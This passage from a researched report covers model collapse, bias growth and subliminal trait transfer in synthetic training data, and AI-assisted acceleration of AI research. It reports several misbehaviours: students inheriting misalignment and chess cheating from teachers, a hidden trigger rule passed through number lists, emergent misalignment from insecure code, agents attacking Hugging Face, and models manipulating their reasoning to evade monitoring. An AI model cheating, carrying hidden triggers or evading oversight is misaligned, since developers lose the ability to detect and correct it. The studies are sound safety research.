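Kang and colleagues object that the theory rests on simplified models such as regression, and that its language experiments are too simple to support strong forecasts. The theory also treats the human data as correct, whereas rewriting can improve a messy web page. In their own pretraining study, rephrased text helped, but textbook-style text often did harm in patterns that resemble the theory's predictions. They suggest that whether the theory applies depends on the type of synthetic text. But their study covered only one round of generation and training, so it can't show what happens when the resulting models generate the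 next dataset. The kind of data also matters for agents, whose success starts to fall at a much lower ratio of synthetic to real attempts than of synthetic to real environments.

### Newer tests on larger models

The early language experiments used models far smaller than the ones people use. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) repeated the loop with OLMo-2, a family of openly available models. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens and then continued pretraining on them. It started each text from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

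| Model | Average on six tests, before | After three rounds | Perplexity on the original pretraining text, before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 59.9% | 58.4 to 59.0% | 11.0 | 11.8 to 12.0 |
| 13 billion parameters | 65.3% | 63.1 to 63.6% | 9.6 | 10.1 to 10.2 |

By the third round, every version was worse on both measures. The only clear improvement was a drop in the larger model's perplexity in the first round, which the next two rounds reversed. The researchers also tried filtering. They ranked the smaller model's texts by how predictable they were to that model and trained it on the middle third, but its average score was unchanged after one round.

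A control experiment showed that the extra training alone didn't cause the decline. Training on a billion tokens of real text raised the smaller model's average to 60.6% and left the larger model's at 65.3%, while training on a billion tokens of its own text lowered the larger model's to 64.5%. The variety of the synthetic text wasn't consistently related to test scores, which is surprising if loss of variety drives collapse. Quality may have mattered more. When GPT-4o compared texts from the smaller model with the original pretraining text, it rated the model's text better in 11% of cases in the first round and 1.4% in the third, when the model started from nothing.

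The losses are small, at most 2.2 points after three rounds, whereas the 2024 experiment ended in nonsense. They still conflict with Alemohammad and colleagues' finding that a small Qwen model improved at reasoning after training on its own unfiltered output. That model trained on about 200 times fewer tokens than OLMo-2 did in a single round, and it may have had more unexpressed ability to bring out. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-training succeeds, it is because of the pipelines people design around the model.

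Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such a pipeline in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. They first trained a Llama model without it, on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems. The model improved at topics it already handled well, such as money, and got worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. A model that writes its own practice problems tends to write the kind it can already solve.

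KITE uses the model's failures to estimate which skills it lacks, then has the model write new problems that need those skills. The model writes several answers to each problem, and KITE favours problems on which the plausible answers disagree moderately, which also focuses training near the limit of the model's ability. A strong outside model then checks the answers. Averaged over four reasoning tests, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters rose from 71.1% to 72.9% with KITE, compared with 71.9% after training on human data. A model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 59.5% to 61.5% with KITE, compared with 60.7% after training on human data.

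The simpler synthetic methods that Luo and colleagues used for comparison also finished slightly above the starting averages, so none of the methods collapsed overall. All of them used the same outside checker. KITE also keeps the original data and retrains the same base model each time, so errors can't build up in the parameters. These protections may have done more to prevent collapse than KITE's way of choosing problems did.

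Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, isolated the effect of selection. In each of ten generations, Llama and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters wrote 50,000 passages and then trained on the ones that were kept. One version of the experiment kept every passage, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the 70% that a larger Llama model rated highest. The larger model rated each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether its meaning survived a summary.

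Luo and colleagues measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without selection, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A short experiment can miss such a collapse, because the first three generations alone would have shown an improvement. Selection by the judge sustained the higher score, but random selection did not. The judge was larger than the models it rated, so the result doesn't show that a model could prevent its own collapse by rating its own output. They cite earlier work by Feng and others in which selection by a verifier also prevented collapse.

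Developers can also change how a model learns from a mixed dataset. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that reduces the weight of tokens the model already predicts with high confidence. After "The capital of France is", for example, a model learns almost nothing from seeing "Paris" again. Giving such tokens less weight gives unusual wording more influence. The method doesn't prevent collapse, but models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they showed signs of it.

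### Model-written text outside the laboratory

The risk of collapse in future models depends partly on how much AI-written text developers collect unintentionally. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a 2026 Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran 490,000 English-language web pages through a program that detects AI writing. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that includes pages from many years. In July 2026, 10% of sampled pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

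The second figure is less certain. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date that a program can read, and these aren't a random sample of the web. However, a separate study based on the Internet Archive also estimated 35% for newly published websites. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and nearly all of those were presumably false alarms. It also flags pages that people wrote and a chatbot edited, so the 35% doesn't mean models wrote a third of new pages from scratch.

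In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged about 9% of pages on .com addresses but only about 1% on .edu and .gov addresses. A developer who filters carefully may therefore collect a smaller share of AI text than the web average. The web resembles accumulation more than replacement, because old human pages remain available. But no older human writing exists about events and technologies that appeared after 2022. If web data did start to cause collapse, recent and obscure subjects would be a sensible place to look for it.

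Model output also gets into data that developers pay people to produce. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors who help improve OpenAI's models, some on projects involving more than ten thousand people. Contractors told him that employers had fired people for using AI to do this work, and one shared what appeared to be their own termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

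These dismissals show that the practice exists, but not how common it is or how much of the material reached a training set. It is also hard to catch. Reviewers were told in an internal document to judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not to use AI detectors, which the document called unreliable. Even a small amount could matter, because a contractor who copies a chatbot's judgement isn't providing the independent judgement that developers pay for. But human work isn't automatically better. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

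### Has a frontier model collapsed?

None of these studies shows that a deployed frontier model has collapsed. The experiments used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and Nakamura and colleagues caution that larger commercial systems may behave differently. Cox writes that some AI models already show signs of collapse but gives no measurements to support this.

A developer who tested a new model against its predecessor would notice late collapse before release. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that collapse is generally considered irreversible. That is true when the original data has been lost, but a developer who has kept the older data and models can go back to them.

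Early collapse would be harder to detect. As Ott notes, average performance can look stable while a model loses rare patterns, so rising benchmark scores don't rule out early collapse. A better test would compare successive models on uncommon languages, obscure facts and unusual writing styles, and count how many different answers each gives to the same open-ended question. To identify the cause, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the suspected synthetic text and one without.

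## What else passes from the teacher to the student?

Model collapse removes content from a model, but training on another model's output can also add traits that the developer didn't ask for. Developers can find many of these by reading the training data. A student learns the teacher's factual errors, and it can pick up a confident style without the accuracy to match, as the early imitations of ChatGPT did. If a teacher declines every question about medicines, the student trains on those refusals as if they were the right answers. Social bias is harder to spot, because each text may look unobjectionable while the collection as a whole is skewed.

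### A bias that grew in model-written biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) first trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 occupations. In each of five further rounds, the model read the first 30 tokens of the biographies, wrote the rest, and was trained further on the result. The researchers then had it choose between two related occupations, such as nurse and physician, for unseen human-written biographies. Their bias score is the average across occupations of the squared difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, so zero means equal accuracy.

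The score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds. When the model kept training on human text instead, the score stayed between about 11 and 13. The model became relatively better at recognising nurses who were women and professors who were men.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before general quality falls. The first round supports this, since the bias score rose to 15.8 while accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, barely moved from 42%. But by the fifth round MMLU accuracy had dropped to 32%, so the later increases in bias occurred in a model that was getting worse overall. In another version of the experiment, the model wrote whole biographies after reading three examples. The bias score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and was back at 13.5 by the fifth, when MMLU accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing. Model-written text increased bias in this small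 model, but not steadily.

### Traits in lists of numbers

A trait can also pass through data that shows no sign of it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues called this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026, according to Hughes, in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. The basic experiment has four steps:

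1. Tell a model that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. After 192, 437 and 362 it might write 654, 823 and 571.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls.
4. Ask this student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student trained on numbers from a model that had no such instruction.

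The student often names owls far more than the control does. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Teacher models passed on traits through code and written reasoning as well as numbers. The researchers also found that students of misaligned teachers, meaning models that tend to act against what people intend, became misaligned too. Hughes describes violent tendencies passing between models even though the training data never mentioned violence.

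OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of those models, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment on open ones in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). Each student trained on 10,000 filtered answers. In their most striking case, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers about politicians, against about 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Gemma, a Google model, showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral, from the French company Mistral, showed almost none.

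Inspecting the numbers would not have exposed the trait. A simple classifier that tried to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet much of the trait can pass through how often each number appears. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number a teacher wrote with a random one drawn at the frequencies the teacher had used. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

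### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training moves the teacher by a small step Δ_T. For any input, let J be the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each parameter. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J Δ_T. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, it moves by

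Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

and the overlap between the two steps is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the teacher's step increased its preference for owls, the student's step can't reduce the student's preference for them. If the student starts from a different base model, it has a different J, and the overlap between the two steps can be positive or negative.

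The theorem allows the effect to be zero, and it covers only small steps. It also doesn't directly apply to a teacher that was only given an instruction, because the teacher's parameters didn't change.

Experiments are broadly consistent with it. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found none between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Tang and colleagues used families of small models that differ in only one or two respects. They counted the students that named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student did.

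| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

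A shared start is therefore not necessary, and one student that shared neither property with its teacher gained 61 points. But transfer between different models is usually rare and weak. The medians overstate this transfer because they leave out every student that failed to beat the controls.

### A side effect of cheap fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original parameters and training a small addition to them. The rank sets how many directions the addition can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer peaked at an intermediate rank and vanished when they trained all the parameters. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

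Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) later disputed this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared. Transfer was strongest at rank 1, where a student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and fell steadily to 3% with full fine-tuning. Penalties that keep the student close to the original model also strengthened transfer, as did more unique examples from the same teacher. These figures are close to a worst case, since the researchers reported results at the learning rate that produced the most transfer. Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning, though only in a model with 160 million parameters. LoRA thus amplifies the effect but isn't its only cause, and low-compute fine-tuning is common enough for that to matter.

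### Skills and conditional behaviour

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that are harder to produce than a liking for owls, which takes only one sentence in a prompt. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated everyday requests, and removed anything about counting or spelling. Training a student from the same base model on 11,000 of these answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In a similar test, a model from another family did not improve.

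The group also transferred a hidden conditional rule. The teacher answered in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for other prompts. A third teacher cheated at computer chess, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

In the main French experiment and the chess experiment, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities, not just its text. With text alone, transferring the French rule took 50 times as much data, and the effect was weaker. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible, but don't claim that it happens in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied.

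### Narrow examples with broad effects

Visible examples can also change behaviour far outside their subject. Feng and colleagues cite work by Betley and others in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code became broadly misaligned, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One plausible explanation is that behaving badly in general is simpler to learn than behaving badly only when writing code.

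This matters for synthetic data because a model can write thousands of examples with the same fault. If a teacher's programs pass their unit tests but share a security flaw, a verifier that checks only whether the programs work will keep them all. A student trained on them may then behave harmfully in ordinary conversation, where people testing its code wouldn't look. Unlike the owl numbers, though, these examples contain a fault that a reviewer or a second check can find and remove.

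Researchers have proposed penalising a student for drifting from the original model, and Soligo and others used such a penalty to keep bad behaviour confined to the subject of the training data. But Feng and colleagues found that similar penalties strengthen subliminal learning, so a developer who adds one to guard against emergent misalignment may make the student more likely to pick up hidden traits from the teacher.

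### Do inherited traits grow or fade?

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each student was a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, trained only on filtered lists of numbers that its predecessor had generated. On 20 prompts about choosing an animal, the first teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers.

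The preference faded, most steeply at the first step, but ten generations are too few to tell whether it would ever reach zero. The averages cover only three lines of descent, and the researchers chose two of them because their teachers wrote unusually many usable lists. The researchers also cite an experiment by Roe and others in which seven traits mostly held steady or faded over repeated rounds. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

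Bias increased only in the biography experiment. The biographies could restate the bias every round, whereas a list of numbers carries only a faint trace of the preference for owls. The biography model was also trained further each round instead of being restarted, but restarting didn't remove the bias. In a version that restarted every round, the score jumped to 17.5 in the first round and then fluctuated between 14 and 18. Vo and colleagues leave a test of hidden traits without restarts to future work.

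### Countermeasures and their costs

Changing the base model is the defence with the best evidence, but it conflicts with some of the most useful training methods. Self-training loops such as STaR start each student from the model that wrote the first data, and distillation from full probabilities works most easily within one model family. A developer who switches bases may have to give up those methods or pay for new pretraining. Switching isn't a complete defence either. Feng and colleagues describe experiments by Draganov and others in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. That prose seems to have kept subtle traces of the preference, which people and model judges could often identify.

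Mixing data from several teachers might dilute a trait that only one of them has. Vo and colleagues call it an open question whether traits would dilute, interfere with or reinforce one another, and none of these studies tests it. Teachers built on the same base model could all push a student in the same direction. Mixing may also reduce variety. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows mathematically that models trained on one another's output become more alike, and small tests with image models were consistent with this.

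Provenance records, which state which model wrote each example, don't remove a trait, but they let a developer find the data that came from a relative of the student, or every dataset from a teacher that later proves faulty. The records should cover the teacher's own training too. When Tang and colleagues moved statements of a preference from the end of a teacher's training documents to the start, the teacher stayed about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. Keeping such records is fairly simple for data that a developer generates, but text from the web arrives without them. Watermarks, statistical patterns that a developer hides in a model's output, can partly substitute for the missing records. Vo and colleagues cite work by Sander and others in which a purpose-built test could detect a teacher's watermark in its student.

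Since clean-looking data can carry a trait, developers also have to test the student, and the result can depend heavily on how the test is worded. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers under that prompt, but in only about 1% under Qwen's usual prompt. Direct questions can also miss a trait. Many of the student models in Feng and colleagues' study answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, yet put the teacher's animal into their stories.

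A model's internal activity can reveal traits that its answers don't show. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, their tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still leaned towards that of the owl-preferring teachers on every test prompt. Building the probe that measured this required the original teachers and knowledge of the trait, and a developer searching for an unknown problem may have neither.

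A control student, trained the same way on data from an unmodified teacher, shows whether a change came from the teacher or from fine-tuning itself. Adding this control roughly doubles the amount of training, and it helps only if the tests include the situation where the trait appears. For example, the students that had learned to answer in French replied in English to every test prompt without a woman's name.

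## Does the loop speed up progress between generations of frontier models?

Existing models now do much of the work of building new ones, but most of the published evidence is about programming and experiments, not training data. Faster programming can make the next model ready weeks earlier even if its training set contains no model-written text.

Heavy use of AI in development doesn't show that capability compounds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a risk analysis from October 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. By that standard, a company whose models write all its code could still progress at a constant rate.

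### What developers say about training data

Bubeck made the most direct claim about data at the GPT-5 launch in August 2025, when he said that o3 had produced a curriculum for the new model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s New GPT-5 Can Write Software on Demand* reports that the curriculum was meant to improve reasoning and accuracy. In an interview summarised by the newsletter Forward Future, OpenAI's Mark Chen discussed turning to model-generated data as human writing runs short, especially for coding.

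According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, OpenAI listed web content, licensed data, and "human and generated input" as data sources for GPT-5, but otherwise kept its training methods and data private. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Comparing the two models therefore can't separate the effect of o3's curriculum from that of more post-training.

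In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself. Sol's instructions were to find the right settings, choose the chips, launch the training script and check that it ran, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training. He estimated that adapting them would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. Sol's work saved labour, but the reported instructions don't mention writing training data. Luna is also smaller than Sol, so Sol didn't make a stronger successor.

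### Code and experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

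In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as with no AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites the organisation's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

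Tests with a fixed goal avoid the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

METR ran a harder test of this kind. It gave six models a training program that contributors to a public project had already optimised heavily, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. According to The Decoder, the agents made only small contributions. People working on the same project needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% speedup, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. The two tests are compatible if agents find the easy improvements quickly and then run out of them. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026)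 models this idea by comparing an agent to a robot that helps pick apples.

One of Anthropic's projects came closer to the data loop. Agents investigated how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, a problem OpenAI had studied with GPT-2 and GPT-4. The weak supervisor performed worse than a strong model trained on correct answers, and Anthropic measured progress by how much of that gap was closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

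Choosing what to study is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked different Claude models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. These results suggest that newer models choose better next steps than older ones. They don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

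### Agents in OpenAI's research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) described this as more than three days of research output per human day. But OpenAI counted how long the agents ran, and an agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful.

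Agents also needed help with longer jobs. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human intervened at least once. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that it also had much more compute than in 2025.

OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, one of which covers building both code and datasets. In January, most of the work was writing research and infrastructure code. The largest increases OpenAI mentions since then are in writing that code, giving technical help, and monitoring training runs, so it is unclear from its account how much of the work is on datasets.

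The median researcher's daily spending on agents reached more than $600 in mid-August. Willison (2026) guesses that a steep rise from late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model led researchers to use AI more, which is one step in a feedback loop. To complete the loop, the extra use would also have to make the next model better, and spending figures can't show that.

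### A model of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms. They define algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute needed doubles the efficiency.

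They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a common scale using many benchmarks. In a slightly simplified notation, the strength of the loop is

r = a × b × c

where a is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows a 1% rise in research effort, b is the proportional rise in research effort per extra ECI point, and c is the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1. Progress sustains its own acceleration if r is greater than 1. This r plays the same role as the ratio between successive gains in the earlier compounding table.

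The researchers set a at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at about 6.5 from the way ECI scores rise with training compute, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. For r to exceed 1, each ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Suppose a new technique makes training 10% more efficient, which raises the best model's score by about 0.6 points. If each point raises research effort by 9%, the extra effort eventually makes training about another 6% more efficient. The next pass adds about 3%, then about 2%, and the total approaches 25%. If each point raised research effort by 15%, every pass would add about as much as the one before, and at 20% each pass would add more.

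The 9% figure is the researchers' rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If output has since quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point corresponds to an increase of about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself over this period, though it seems to be getting stronger.

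### How firm is that conclusion?

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved, and the paper lists several estimates. Applying its formula to each one, with research effort still tripling every year, gives these results:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at frontier scale | 18% |
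| 3 times (used in the paper) | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may have grown more than threefold, which would raise the threshold again.

The 9% figure is no more certain. It combines a productivity estimate for Mythos Preview with the ECI score of a different model, Opus 4.8. It is also an average over 16 points, which could hide a recent rise. If the first eight points multiplied output by 1.2 and the last eight by 3.3, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last eight would have raised output by about 16%.

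The estimate should also be lower because the survey asked about people's output, and research needs chips as well as labour. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, roughly the share of training costs that went to researchers' salaries in an earlier estimate, then quadrupling people's output raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% per ECI point.

Cunningham and colleagues also calculate b from spending, as

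b = γ × S

where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI models to do research, and γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more copies of the old one. Existing estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at the top of that range, AI labour would have to take up about half of all research spending for b to reach 15%.

The share of research compute spent on running coding models internally is not known for any laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the company's share grew 100-fold in six months but doesn't give the starting point, so it could have gone from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress.

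METR (2026), written by two of the paper's coauthors, describes the calibration as very loose and says a long, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. It also avoids using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development and others only to full automation. A laboratory could therefore claim to have achieved it under the broader definition while still being far from full automation.

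### Has the pace changed?

Anthropic says the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from seven. But its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, and the ECI has recently risen at a steady rate.

Neither result rules out a smaller effect, and a steady pace of progress is hard to interpret because the inputs have grown so fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that frontier laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows more than threefold a year. If new ideas are becoming harder to find, all that growth and help from AI may be needed just to keep the pace constant. But a faster pace could also come entirely from more people and chips.

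### Where a speed-up could stall

Computing power is the most obvious limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. Agents that propose ten times as many experiments are of limited use if the company can't run those experiments. Some algorithmic improvements also make a difference only in very large training runs, so discovering them sooner wouldn't help much until the chips were available.

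Checking the results is another limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole job takes 28% of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speed-up couldn't exceed 5 times.

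AI may also advance fastest where results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to speed up narrow tasks, such as making code run faster, before harder ones, such as designing new architectures. Some of the easy tasks have limited room for improvement. If software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI research can at most double that efficiency. Progress could therefore speed up for a while, then slow once the easy improvements are nearly finished.

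People still decide which problems are worth studying. Anthropic argues that this need not slow progress much, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It claims that its evidence implies compounding acceleration even if Claude never develops good research taste, with people spending most of their time on the small fraction of work that sets direction. Amdahl's law suggests a weaker conclusion. If people keep doing 5% of the original work at the same speed, research can become at most 20 times faster, and then it stops accelerating. For the gains to continue, each new model would have to take over some of that 5% or make people faster at it.

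In an essay that Kahn describes, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to be increasingly limited by whether developers can be confident in their monitoring of AI systems. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but advanced models can manipulate that reasoning or complete some complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. He also thinks the best argument for training smarter models quickly is the need to build defences, an argument Kahn finds circular.

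Restricting work on one model can redirect research more than reduce it. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in August it restricted work on Astra further. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but a 17% rise for other models offset about 85% of the loss.

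Forecasts differ widely. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor autonomously. His forecast is compatible with the METR ones, because a system could automate the work of building its successor without making it much faster.

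### Separating synthetic data from everything else

Company-wide trends can't show how much of any speed-up comes from synthetic data. Coding agents and data generators improved over the same period, while laboratories also hired more staff and bought more chips. Revenue creates another loop, since better models bring in money for more computing power and human-written data.

The usual measure of algorithmic progress hides the contribution of data too. Researchers count any improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, and that includes gains from better training text. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They suggest that better filtering of pretraining text is probably a one-time gain, while developers could go on automating the production of post-training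 data. They also expect AI systems could help design better environments for reinforcement learning. If they are right, synthetic data could be a large part of the feedback, but their calculation doesn't measure it separately.

The researchers propose randomised trials of how much more capable models add to productivity. To isolate synthetic data, a developer could vary two things independently: which model writes the training data, and which model helps the engineers. Each combination would use the same human data, starting model and amount of training compute. These invented scores show what such a trial could reveal:

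| | Engineers use the older model | Engineers use the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Older model writes the data | 50 | 54 |
| Newer model writes the data | 53 | 60 |

Here, better data adds 3 points when the engineers use the older model and 6 when they use the newer one, a difference that the overall rise from 50 to 60 doesn't show. It could arise because the newer model's better coding help produces a better data pipeline.

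Measuring the result as a reduction in training compute would make it comparable with other kinds of progress. If data from the newer model let a developer reach the same score with 20% less compute, algorithmic efficiency would be 1.25 times as high. At a steady rate of threefold a year, that gain would take about a fifth of a year. Repeating the trial with data written by the resulting models would test whether the gains compound.

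A full-scale comparison would require training several frontier models just for that purpose. Using smaller models would make it affordable, but the result might not hold for frontier models, since the best amount and kind of synthetic text can change with model size and training length.

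## Do deployed agents improve from their own activity?

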